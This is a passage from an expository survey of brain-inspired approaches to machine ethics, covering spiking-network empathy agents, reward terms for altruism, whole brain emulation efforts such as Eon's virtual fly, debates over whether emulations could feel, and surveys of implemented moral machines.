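Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has copied much more of the brain. In *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, Feng, Zeng and Lu (2022) object that most programs for artificial empathy treat emotion as a label to attach to a face or voice, with no internal state behind it. They wanted an agent that learns to recognise another's pain by first being in pain itself.

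Their model is a *spiking neural network*, whose units, like neurons, signal by brief pulses. Incoming pulses raise a unit's voltage, which leaks away over time. If the voltage exceeds 60 millivolts, the unit fires and its voltage resets to zero. Under a rule called *spike-timing-dependent plasticity*, a connection strengthens if the sending unit fires just before the receiving unit and weakens if it fires just after. With the paper's settings, a gap of 5 milliseconds adds about 0.15 to the connection if the sending unit fires first and subtracts about 0.006 if it fires second.

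The network has three modules:

- The *emotion module* has 40 units. It stands for areas such as the anterior cingulate cortex, which researchers often associate with pain.
- The *motor module* has 50 units and stands for three areas that plan and carry out movement, including the supplementary motor area and the primary motor cortex.
- The *perception module* has 40 units and stands for areas that process sights and sounds.

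Feng and colleagues wanted the motor module to develop *mirror neurons*, cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Researchers first found these cells in macaque monkeys in the early 1990s.

The agent, called A, explores a grid and bumps into a dangerous object. The damage makes it move the wrong way, for example left instead of right. It detects the error, its pain units fire, and they activate motor units that turn it red, which is its equivalent of crying out. About 200 milliseconds later, it sees its own colour while the motor units are still firing, which strengthens the connection from "seeing red" to "turning red". After 100 rounds, the sight of another red agent is enough to activate A's motor units and, through them, its pain units.

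The model also contains *anti-mirror neurons*, which fire when A acts but stop firing when it only watches another agent act. As a result, A doesn't turn red when it sees another agent in pain. This is useful because two agents that turned red at the sight of each other might never stop.

The rescue task is based on an experiment in which rats learned to free trapped companions. A second agent, B, gets hurt in a danger zone and turns red. A is in a safe zone with a switch that opens a passage between the zones. At first A touches the switch by accident. B escapes and recovers, and A's pain units stop firing. The program treats this relief as a reward, so A learns to go to the switch as quickly as possible.

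### What the spikes contribute

The paper explains A's pain through the *free energy principle*, an influential theory that brains work to keep the gap between prediction and sensation small. In the program, the agent predicts where its five corners will be after a move and adds up the squared errors. If it goes left instead of right, every corner is 50 units from its predicted position, which gives 5 × 50² = 12,500. The program caps the total at 3,125 and then checks only whether it is greater than zero, so pain is either on or off.

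A chooses its route using a table of the value of each move, as a simple model-free learner does, and needs the spiking network only to detect whether B is in pain. A programmer could replace the network's 130 units with an instruction to deduct points for as long as B is red, and A should learn the same route to the switch. Feng and colleagues don't report a comparison with such a program, or how removing the mirror or anti-mirror units affects the rescue.

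They show that mirror neurons can develop through a plausible learning rule, which may interest neuroscientists whether or not it improves a robot. To get this result, they fixed by hand the links from the emotion module to the motor module and the arrangement that produces the anti-mirror neurons.

A could also earn its reward by looking away instead of rescuing B, because either would stop A's own pain. The grid gives A no way to look away, but an agent on a ward could do so, just as people who find another's suffering unbearable sometimes leave the room.

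In *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave the agent a task of its own to balance against helping. In their model, empathy affects simulated dopamine release, and inhibitory neurons can reduce the empathy. Agents with more empathy were more inclined to help. Lowering the 0.5 in Yoshida and Man's formula should have much the same effect without simulating neurons.

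The group has also built a spiking model of cognitive empathy. *AI with Cognitive Empathy for Reducing Safety Risks of Others* (2022) describes the model's purpose as actively helping other agents to avoid danger. This is compatible with Yoshida and Man's results, in which cognitive agents let their partners starve, because those agents had no aim of preventing harm to others. An agent that already has that aim can use knowledge of another's danger to act on it.

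### The child in the vat

A later study from Zeng's group has the controls that the 2022 study lacked. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, based their task on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang breaks a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. Their agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for every step. It can smash vats, some with a person trapped inside. The task's own score does not reward rescuing people or sparing empty vats.

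The agent also imagines having other goals. The program generates many random goals, and the agent uses its experience to estimate how well it could do at each from any position. An agent that climbs into a vat is stuck there for the rest of the episode, so it learns that being in a vat is bad for almost any goal. It then imagines being in the trapped person's position and estimates how much better off the person would be if the agent smashed the vat. It doesn't need to know what the person wants, because hardly any goal is easier to reach from inside a vat.

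The reward has two extra terms. The *empathy term* is the average change in the other person's prospects. The *side-effect term* penalizes anything that worsens the agent's own prospects. This discourages needless damage, since breaking a vat rules out any goal that needs it intact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking a vat lowers the agent's prospects by 0.5 and frees a person whose prospects rise by 7. The gain far outweighs the loss, so the agent should break the vat. If the vat is empty, only the loss of 0.5 remains, and the agent should walk around it.

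Tong and colleagues trained agents with each combination of terms. These are the results for three of their six layouts:

| Terms in the reward | People rescued, vat on the shortest route | People rescued, vat off the route | Empty vats left whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own task only | 98.7% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Own task and side effects | 0.3% | 0% | 99.5% |
| Own task and empathy | 100% | 99.8% | 0.7% |
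| All three | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The agent whose only goal was its own task rescued nearly everyone in the first layout, because smashing the vat cleared its path. A test in that layout alone would have suggested that the agent was altruistic, but moving the vat off its route showed that it was not. In another layout, the agent with all three terms took a longer route to a trapped person, because a blow from the nearer side would also have broken an empty vat.

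Most of these agents used an ordinary neural network. Tong and colleagues then replaced its units with spiking ones and found that the method still worked well. They call this natural because the method is "essentially model independent". Their results therefore suggest that the method depends on the empathy term rather than on the spikes. They describe the agent's ability as theory of mind, another name for cognitive empathy. It is closer to affective empathy by Yoshida and Man's definitions, because the other's situation changes the agent's reward.

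### Mirror neurons without help

If altruism came from mirroring another's distress, units that mirror distress should lead to helping. In the master's dissertation *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) looked for such units in small non-spiking networks. The networks learned a game in which two characters, Frog and Toad, cross rough ground together. A character that runs out of energy gets stuck and holds up both. Wyrick labelled about six million positions with Frog's best move, which was sometimes to give Toad energy, and trained the networks to predict that move.

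Some units responded to distress in either character. In one network, a unit's average activity was 0.003 when neither was in distress, 0.054 when Frog was, 0.039 when Toad was and 0.129 when both were. The game marks distress in either character with the same number, 9, so these units may look like mirror neurons simply because they respond to 9s.

Wyrick then traced the network's pathways from the strengths of its connections. The units that mirrored distress fed mainly into a pathway for leaping clear of the rough ground, which protects Frog. A second pathway led to helping and relied on units that distinguished the two characters. A third also led to helping but combined both kinds of unit, and Wyrick regards it as the network's version of affective empathy. Connection strengths are weaker evidence than switching units off would provide, but the pathways fit what often happens in people,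 whose first reaction to another's pain may be to protect themselves. To help, they also have to register that the pain is somebody else's.

The mirror pattern was strongest early in training and faded as the network's predictions improved. The network learned to help from Wyrick's labels, which marked when helping was the best move, so the experiment can't show that mirroring produces the motive to help.

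### Predicting a partner and caring about one

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) separated prediction from concern more cleanly. Its agents use *active inference*, a framework based on the free energy principle in which an agent chooses the actions it expects to keep its free energy low. In the paper's experiments, this choice depends mostly on expected payoffs.

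The agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points a round, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent weights its partner's payoff by *λ* and its own by 1 − *λ*. It may also have a module that learns to predict what the partner will do.

Selfish agents (*λ* = 0) never both cooperated in the same round, with or without the prediction module. When both agents had the module and a *λ* of 0.6, they cooperated with each other in 95 per cent of rounds.

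But an agent with a *λ* of 0.6 also cooperated with partners that exploited it. Against a partner that always defected, it predicted the defections almost perfectly but kept cooperating, so it earned nothing while its partner earned 5 points a round.

Oddly, an agent with a *λ* of 0.3 would cooperate with a partner certain to defect, but defect against one certain to cooperate. Against the defector, cooperating gives the agent 0 and the partner 5, a weighted total of 5*λ*. Defecting gives each of them 1, for a total of 1, so the agent prefers to cooperate if *λ* is above 0.2. Against the cooperator, cooperating has a total of 3 and defecting a total of 5(1 − *λ*), so the agent prefers to cooperate only if *λ* is above 0.4. The agent has a reason to favour the defector, who gains 4 points from its cooperation, while the cooperator gains only 3. But most people would call this unfair, and predicting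 the partner's behaviour more accurately would not correct it.

Albarracin and colleagues say that their result does not depend on active inference, and they expect the same result from any design that separates predicting a partner from valuing the partner's outcomes. They credit active inference with expressing an agent's own interests, its partner's interests and the value of new information on a single scale. They also cautiously compare psychopathy to an agent that predicts others well but gives little weight to their outcomes.

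One way to protect agents from exploitation is to make their concern for a partner depend on how that partner behaves. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, designed agents that give one another gifts but learn from their social relationships how to avoid being exploited. This makes sense among players who compete as equals, but it could go badly wrong on a hospital ward, where the patients who can give least in return are often those who most need care.

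### Is empathy a good guide?

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that sharing other people's feelings is a poor guide to right action even in human beings. He compares empathy to a spotlight that picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. It favours people who are close to us, attractive or similar to us, and barely responds to how many people need help. In one experiment he discusses, people asked to imagine the feelings of a girl with a fatal illness were more willing to move her up the waiting list for treatment, ahead of children with a stronger claim. Bloom instead recommends careful reasoning about how to help, together with compassion, by which he means concern for others' welfare that doesn't require feeling what they feel.

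Some of this applies less to machines than to people. A designer could give an agent many partners and count all their drives equally:

*D* = *D*(self) + 0.5 × (*D*₁ + *D*₂ + *D*₃ + ...)

Ten starving partners would then count ten times as much as one, and their appearance wouldn't matter. Such an agent is arguably closer to Bloom's compassion than to the empathy he attacks, because its reward depends on others' welfare whether or not it feels anything. Albarracin and colleagues say that their *λ* stands for concern and that they do not model shared feeling.

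Partiality could return when the agent has to infer its partners' states. Yoshida and Man's decoder works because the Partner expresses hunger exactly as the Possessor does. A partner that expressed hunger differently might look well fed, and the agent would neglect it in favour of partners more like itself, even though the formula gave them all equal weight. Wyrick wants machines to have affective empathy but warns that it can produce favouritism towards one's own group, and suggests taking other perspectives to correct this.

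A deeper difficulty is that some moral considerations don't appear in anyone's state of need. The patient who has secretly stopped taking his heart tablets may feel well, and he will be upset if the nurse tells the doctor. A machine whose reward depended on how he feels today would have a reason to keep quiet, and one whose reward depended on his heart would have a reason to speak. Neither would treat keeping his secret as a duty to him. A breach of confidence that he never discovered and that did him no harm would not lower either machine's reward. If the hospital thinks it should, it has to add a rule or another term to the reward, and these models of empathy provide no basis for choosing between them.

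## Whole brain emulation: copying the brain without a theory of morality

An engineer who sets the reward for an empathic agent still has to decide what the machine should care about. Copying an entire human brain would avoid that decision. If a copy of the nurse's brain worked like the original, it would weigh the patient's secret against his heart as she does, and nobody would need to know how she does it.

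In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) worked out what copying a brain would take. Engineers would scan one particular brain in detail and build a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way. They would need a list of the brain's parts and the local rules for how each part responds to its neighbours. They would have to know how a connection between two neurons reacts to a pulse, but not why that connection helps a nurse keep a confidence.

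Sandberg and Bostrom accept that engineers would need some understanding of the brain as a whole, because they would have to know which details to scan and how to tell whether the copy works. To check a copy of the nurse, the hospital would need a good record of how she treats patients, even if it had no theory of why she treats them that way.

An emulation is more than a good imitation. Let *x* be the state of the brain, *I* its input, and *f* the rule that produces its next state:

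next *x* = *f*(*I*, *x*)

A program *simulates* the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and *emulates* it if its rule for changing state also matches *f*. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. Such a model could write in the nurse's style and repeat her views on confidentiality, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would remember the event or report that it couldn't remember it.

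### How fine the copy must be

A copy that included every atom would be far too large to run. Sandberg and Bostrom hope that the brain has *scale separation*, meaning that events above a certain size don't depend on the details below it. Engineers can copy what a computer does without modelling the currents in its wires, because small variations in current don't turn a 1 into a 0. They can't ignore the small details of turbulent water, because small eddies affect large ones. If the brain has no scale separation at any level of detail that a computer could handle, emulation won't work.

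Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven possible levels of detail. The coarsest describes the mind as a set of modules, roughly as LIDA does. The fourth is a network of spiking neurons. The fifth adds the voltages and ion channels inside each neuron, the sixth adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals, and the eleventh includes quantum interactions. Finer levels need much more computing power but less theory, since scientists understand the mechanics of molecules better than they understand what a region of cortex does.

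In an informal poll that Sandberg and Bostrom took at a workshop in 2007, most of the experts expected that a copy would need a level between the fourth and the sixth. The question is still open, and Zanichelli and colleagues list it among the field's main unsolved problems.

Even a very detailed copy would not make every decision the original would have made. A circuit of three neurons can be chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can grow until the copy and the original behave differently. But a living brain is noisy, so the nurse herself might decide differently if she lived the same night twice. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore ask only that the copy stay within the range of what the original might have done.

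They also distinguish several kinds of success, and the differences matter for morality. A *species generic* emulation would show the full range of typical human behaviour and be able to learn, but need not resemble any particular person. It would presumably need an upbringing before it could be trusted to work on a ward. An *individual* emulation would keep most of one person's memories and skills, which is what the hospital wants from the nurse's copy.

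### Wiring, recordings and a working model

Zanichelli and colleagues say that an emulation requires a map of the brain's wiring, recordings of its activity, and a working model that combines them. To make the map, called a *connectome*, researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly or when they fire, so researchers also need recordings from a living brain.

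The table gives the position in late 2025, mostly from Zanichelli and colleagues:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Whole nervous system, about ten times | About half the neurons |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, corrections under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain | Whole brain, but not every neuron separately |
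| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | About 1 million neurons |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, mostly uncorrected | Tiny samples from patients |

Mapping neural wiring has become much cheaper. The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At that rate, mapping a mouse brain would still cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would lower the cost for a human brain to $86 billion. This may be optimistic, because mammals' neurons are large and have complicated shapes, so people take longer to correct the tracing.

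The shortage of recordings is harder to fix. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see individual pulses. The most common method for recording large numbers of neurons usually takes between one and thirty readings a second, which is too slow to catch many pulses, and a session lasts only minutes or hours. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an attempt to predict neural activity in a worm that has only 300 neurons, using recordings of 284 worms. The researchers would need about 8,400 worms to extend good predictions from about 20 time steps to 180.

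Physical limits will probably rule out complete recordings in mammals for the foreseeable future. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning from small animals how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, then applying this to the wiring of larger brains. The nurse's copy would depend heavily on this step. Her moral judgement relies on areas such as the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which a fly doesn't have, so engineers would be applying rules from simpler brains to areas where those rules are hardest to check.

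The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish in three to eight years. It estimated that human emulation was a few decades away.

### Eon's fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. About two days later, its chief executive announced that the company had "uploaded" a fruit fly.

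Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more cautious and explains how the demonstration works. The virtual fly's brain is an existing model of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, taken from a real fly's connectome. Each neuron is a simple spiking unit, much like those in the Chinese Academy's model of pain. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the first neuron's probable neurotransmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits the second.

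Eon connected this brain to a published 87-joint model of a fly's body. When the virtual fly's leg touches sugar, the program activates the brain's taste neurons, calculates the effect on the rest of the network over the next 15 milliseconds, and checks a few neurons that control movement. If a neuron for feeding is active, the fly extends its mouthparts. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, its new position changes what it senses, and the cycle repeats.

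A real fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and Eon used only a handful. Its engineers chose by hand how strongly each one should affect the body. The leg movements come from separate controllers already trained to imitate a walking fly. The model has a visual system, but Eon concedes that what the simulated fly sees has little influence on what it does.

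Neuroscientists disagree about what such networks can explain. One of them, Bing Wen Brunton, worked with colleagues to test how much of the behaviour comes from the fly's brain by connecting a simulated worm's nervous system to a fly's body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that, after training, the worm's 300 neurons could make the fly walk. Srinivas Turaga, who studies connectome models, thinks a random network might manage it too. The trained link between brain and legs can produce most of the behaviour. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and one of Zanichelli's co-authors, told The Transmitter it was fair to say that the model was not a full copy of a fly.

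The chief executive's announcement, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), reports "91% behavior accuracy" for the fly without explaining what that measures. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, by Carboncopies, an organisation that supports brain emulation, calls for agreed definitions and tests before anyone makes such claims. The evidence for the brain model is better than that from the video. Even without a body, the model had correctly predicted how several of the fly's feeding and grooming circuits respond, so the wiring contains a good deal of information about behaviour.

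The same problem could arise with a copy of the nurse. Suppose engineers connected a rough model of her brain to a language model that had learned to turn brain activity into speech. If the combination gave good advice about the heart tablets, all of it might come from the language model. The engineers could use Brunton's method to check, by substituting a model of someone else's brain, or a random network, and seeing whether the advice changed.

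### What the wiring leaves out

Some of the gaps in Eon's model are already closing. In September 2026, researchers published a complete connectome of a male fly's central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) notes that it includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so modellers can now trace signals from the senses through the brain to the neurons that drive the muscles, where Eon had to guess. But a better wiring map still leaves out several things that moral conduct depends on.

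One is learning. The connections in Eon's fly never change, so it can't form long-term memories. Real flies remember how their fights ended and learn from failed courtships. A copy of the nurse with the same limitation might remember her training but forget by the next morning that she had promised to keep her patient's secret.

The copy could also lose some of what the nurse had learned before the scan. Electron microscopes show little of the chemistry that determines how strong a connection is, and counting synapses gives only an estimate of that strength. If some of the effects of her upbringing lie in that chemistry, a copy made from her wiring alone would lack part of her character. Researchers have made some progress with simple circuits. Januszewski and Jain describe a study that combined a connectome of part of the elephantnose fish's brain with other evidence to explain in detail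 how the circuit learns.

The wiring also leaves out *neuromodulators*, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how large groups of neurons respond. Without being rewired, a fly reacts differently to the same sugar when hungry than when full, and can become more aggressive when kept alone. Crockett's work on serotonin suggests that moral judgement depends on this chemistry too. A copy with all the nurse's connections but the wrong serotonin level might give verdicts she would reject. Zanichelli and colleagues report that brain models still mostly omit neuromodulators, and that researchers can track only a small fraction of the hundreds that are known.

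Sandberg and Bostrom assume that engineers would have to simulate the brain and some parts of the body. The skin responses in the card game suggest that the simulation might have to include bodily reactions. The nurse's copy would need a substitute for whatever her heart and stress hormones contribute to her alarm about the patient. It might not need to reproduce her tiredness at the end of a double shift, and leaving that out could make the copy a better nurse, though a less faithful one.

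Engineers would also have trouble telling whether a copy reproduced the particular individual it was made from. Even genetically identical flies have lasting quirks, such as a tendency to turn left. For the nurse, the relevant quirks would include how long she hesitates before breaking a confidence. To check that a copy has its original's quirks, researchers need both the wiring and a record of behaviour or brain activity from the same animal. Datasets that combine the two are extremely rare, though Google's researchers have released a preliminary one for a single larval zebrafish.

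### A digital twin without the wiring

Researchers can't slice up a living person's brain, so some are using brain imaging to model the human brain instead. In November 2026 Stanford University announced a project to build a *digital twin* of it, a model that predicts how the brain will respond. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. That is about 140 hours per person, far more than in any of the moral judgement studies.

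The team will record brain activity during each task twice, once with a powerful MRI scanner that locates activity to within about a millimetre, and once with magnetic sensors that time it to within about a millisecond. According to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), the team hopes a model that matches both kinds of recording and people's behaviour will reveal finer detail than either kind of recording contains.

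That may require more than the data can provide. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains thousands of neurons, and many arrangements of them could produce the same overall signal. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that even recordings of single neurons often don't settle how a model should work unless researchers also disturb the neurons and observe the effects. By their definitions, Stanford's model would be a simulation. It might predict which parts of a nurse's brain become active when a patient confides in her, but it wouldn't contain her memories or make her decisions.

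The project could still be useful for machine ethics. Karpov and colleagues found that training language models on brain scans didn't improve their moral verdicts, but they had scans from only one experiment. Stanford plans to share its data with other researchers, who could repeat the test with much more data if some of the tasks involve moral judgement. The first experiments cover attention, memory and language.

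### Would the copy feel anything?

If engineers overcame all these problems and the nurse's copy behaved just as she does, functionalists would say that it had a mind like hers. On their view, a state is pain or guilt because of its causes and effects, and a faithful copy would preserve both. Emulation relies here on multiple realisability.

The best-known opponent of this view was John Searle, who called his position *biological naturalism*. In 1980 he imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The man answers perfectly without understanding any of his answers, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He thought this was true even of a program that imitated every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, and Searle saw no reason why a simulated brain should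 think. He did accept that a machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

Searle's storm comparison doesn't show whether an emulated brain would feel anything. A simulated storm isn't wet, but a simulated calculator does add, and the dispute is over whether feeling is more like wetness or more like addition.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, build a different argument on recent work by Alexander Lerchner. They hold that a computation is a description that somebody applies to a physical system, not something in the system itself. For example, a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high computes "and" if we read a high voltage as 1, but "or" if we read it as 0. They argue that pain can't consist in computation, because whether a creature is in pain can't depend on how an observer reads it. They think that consciousness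 depends instead on metabolism and the other processes by which a living thing maintains itself, though they don't rule out an artificial system with similar processes.

A functionalist can reply that the voltages affect one another in the same way whatever we call them, and that an emulation is meant to copy this causal pattern. Some philosophers now define computation in terms of such physical mechanisms. Bishop and Nasuto answer that an observer still has to decide where the mechanism begins and ends and which differences in voltage count. People do make such choices, but it doesn't follow that the pattern exists only in the observer's interpretation. Their positive claim that metabolism is what matters needs separate evidence, and it is hard to see what experiment could provide it, since a copy that felt nothing would still say that it had feelings.

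Some researchers doubt that brains compute at all. The neuroscientists Luiz Pessoa and Xaq Pitkow and the philosopher Luis Favela debated the question in The Transmitter's *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* (December 2026). Emulation doesn't require brains to compute. A computer can predict where planets will be, even though planets don't compute their orbits. Sandberg and Bostrom assume only that a computer can calculate whatever in the brain affects behaviour. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) notes the objection that a digital model can only approximate a brain that changes continuously. But if the errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, they shouldn't make the nurse's copy behave differently from her.

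The dispute about feeling may not matter to a hospital that wants good verdicts and good conduct. Sandberg and Bostrom think that an emulation could fill a human job even if we make no strong assumption about consciousness. But if consciousness changes what neurons do, as a few of the theories that Bishop and Nasuto discuss suggest, a copy without it would eventually behave differently from the original. On Véliz's view, a copy that felt nothing could not be a full moral agent, however well it looked after its patients.

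### Copying one person's faults

Andregg hopes that people will use emulation to keep up with superintelligent AI. He says a good upload would be "aligned" because it would have "your values, memories, relationships, and moral intuitions". It would also have your prejudices, so if the nurse is more patient with people who remind her of her father, her copy would be too.

A hospital already tolerates such faults in its staff, but copying one nurse many times would make them worse in at least one way. The copies would all have the same blind spots, so the hospital would lose the chance that one nurse notices what another misses.

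Andregg also describes uploads as editable, which suggests that engineers could remove the faults, but they would have trouble if they had copied the brain without understanding it. The brain has no separate moral part, so a change that made the nurse less partial might also affect her memory or her warmth towards patients. Engineers could find out only by making the change and observing its effects on her.

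The copy's circumstances would also differ from the nurse's. She has a family, colleagues who would notice if she were cruel, and a licence she could lose. Her copy might have none of these, and it might run many times faster than the people around it. So her good record would be weaker evidence of how the copy would behave than of how she would.

The best argument on the other side is that people understand human failings much better than those of a new kind of AI. Zanichelli and colleagues report that some researchers expect machines built like human brains to be easier to align with human values for roughly this reason. A hospital could also choose an unusually good nurse to copy. Both points have some force, but only if the copy matches the original in the ways that matter morally. An early copy with the wrong serotonin level, or one unable to form new memories, might fail in ways that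 no human does.

### Beings that might suffer

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, considers what researchers might do to the copies. They will copy animals long before they copy a human, and nobody knows whether those copies will feel anything. His principle of analogy, as BioEdge reports it, is that we should treat an emulation as though it might have whatever mental properties the original had. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he gives the example that if it is cruel to pinch a real mouse's tail, we should treat it as cruel to pinch an emulated mouse's tail.

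The principle is a precaution, so it doesn't depend on whether functionalism is true. Researchers who are careful with an emulated mouse that feels nothing lose some time and convenience, but if the mouse can feel pain, careless researchers could hurt it every time they restart the program. Virtual animals might eventually spare real ones, but Gizmodo reports Sandberg as saying that researchers will probably have to test on living animals before their simulations are accurate enough to replace them.

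The principle is harder to apply to a partial copy. Eon's fly has a fly's wiring but no hunger, hormones or long-term memory, and scientists aren't sure that even real flies feel pain. Andregg writes that his company takes the possibility of experience seriously and is working to give the fly a rich environment. But the model's connections never change and what it sees barely affects it, so it's unclear what a richer environment would do for it.

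The risk with human copies would be greatest at the start. Engineers would probably make many faulty copies before a good one, and some of the faulty ones might be conscious people with something like severe brain damage. Carboncopies lists discarding imperfect emulations among the field's ethical problems. Testing on animals first would reduce the number of human failures, but it would require a great many animals, both living and emulated. *Sims and Vulnerability* argues that protecting conscious emulations depends mainly on designing the right institutions and shouldn't be left to the conscience of individual researchers. That seems right, since a company that owned an emulation could pause, copy or delete it without anyone outside knowing.

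If a successful copy had the nurse's memories and feelings, it would remember agreeing to the scan, but it might not want to spend every night on the ward. It would have as good a claim as she does to refuse, so the hospital would have to ask whether it wanted to do the job.

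## What machine ethics has taken from neuroscience and neuroethics

Nobody has yet built a moral machine by copying a brain. Designers have mostly drawn on other sources, and two surveys of what they built roughly show how much they took from brain research.

### Counting the sources

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, searched eight databases for the word "implementation" together with any of seven names for the field, such as "machine ethics" and "artificial morality". They kept 37 of the 706 results. To be included, a paper had to focus mainly on ethical behaviour and describe its system in enough detail for someone to build it. They then followed up related work, and other papers by the same authors, until they found nothing new that met these criteria. The final set had 49 papers describing 48 machines.

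Two philosophers and a computer scientist sorted the papers by the type of ethical theory behind each system:

| Basis of the system | Entries |
|---|---|
| Rules or duties | 15 |
| Consequences | 9 |
| Case-by-case judgement | 2 |
| A mixture of theories | 12 |
| Left to whoever sets up the system | 4 |
| Unclear | 8 |

The entries add up to 50 because one paper describes two systems.

The survey has no category for brain research, so we have to look for it in the summaries of the individual papers. The clearest cases are three of the 50 entries: two papers on LIDA and the model by Cervantes and colleagues. The survey lists all three under "unclear", and only Cervantes and colleagues set out to imitate neural mechanisms. A more generous count would add two systems that draw on psychology, a healthcare program with a model of emotional intelligence and a household robot that runs on Soar,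 a general-purpose model of cognition. The household robot also scores its options against Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which come from science fiction. At least three systems in the survey use some version of those laws, about as many as clearly draw on brain research.

Designers more often relied on ethical principles, as Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson did with EthEl, a program designed to make sure that elderly patients take their medicine. A supervisor enters the time of each dose, how much harm missing it could do, and how many hours the harm would take to reach its maximum. EthEl's duties come from four standard principles of medical ethics. Its task is very close to the nurse's problem with the heart tablets, and the Andersons tackled it without any information about nurses' brains.

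Logical reasoning was the most common technique in the papers Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed, and only about a tenth of the papers relied purely on learning. More than half had no evaluation or only an informal one. The others compared a system's answers with those of experts or ordinary people, checked them against the law, or proved that the program met its specification. The survey lists no evaluation that used brain data.

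These figures probably understate the influence of neuroscience on research about moral machines in general. The survey left out models of human moral decision-making that nobody could implement from the description, and it appeared before most of the work on empathic agents. It would also have missed researchers who don't use any of the field's seven names. But it fairly represents what people who called their work machine ethics had built by 2020.

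One would most expect to find the brain's influence in reinforcement learning, since the same learning rule describes dopamine neurons. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) narrowed 605 search results to a few dozen papers, giving the final number as both 62 and 48. They list 13 papers under the values of human experts, 12 under duties, 11 under consequences, 4 under virtue and 5 under "others", with two papers appearing twice. These counts are uncertain because most of the papers didn't state an ethical theory, and the reviewers classed a paper as consequentialist if it had no explicit rules or norms.

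They have no heading for psychology or neuroscience either, but they record which part of the learning system researchers changed to make an agent behave ethically. In 22 papers it was the reward. In two papers, for example, an agent learns to play a "vegan" version of the video game Pac-Man, in which eating the ghosts is wrong. The agent may learn somewhat as a brain does, but the rule against eating ghosts came from the programmers.

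### Schieman's case for borrowing

The philosopher Kevin Schieman thinks this neglect is a mistake. In his dissertation, *In View of Ourselves* (2022), he argues that many areas of AI have benefited from neuroscience while machine ethics has mostly gone without it. He thinks this is partly because the brain has no moral module, and neuroscientists can't yet explain how the many brain systems behind moral thought interact.

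Schieman thinks that builders can already use what neuroscientists know. This knowledge could suggest better designs for machines and ways to solve difficult cognitive problems, and it might help people understand their relationships with machines. But he advises builders to study how the brain performs a particular function and use that to design something similar, rather than model human moral cognition as a whole.

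The patients with ventromedial damage seem to lack a warning signal before a bad choice, which suggests how this might work. A builder could give the nursing machine a fast, crude check that makes it pause for further analysis whenever a patient mentions medicine. The check would work somewhat like the nurse's sense of alarm, but would not be affected by tiredness or by favouritism towards some patients.

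An engineer could also think of such a check without having heard of the patients, which is the main weakness in the case for borrowing. The surveys support Schieman's claim that the field has neglected neuroscience, but this neglect has held the field back only if designs based on the brain work better than those that engineers come up with anyway. Testing this would require building both kinds and comparing them on the same cases.

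### Borrowing from minds and from cases

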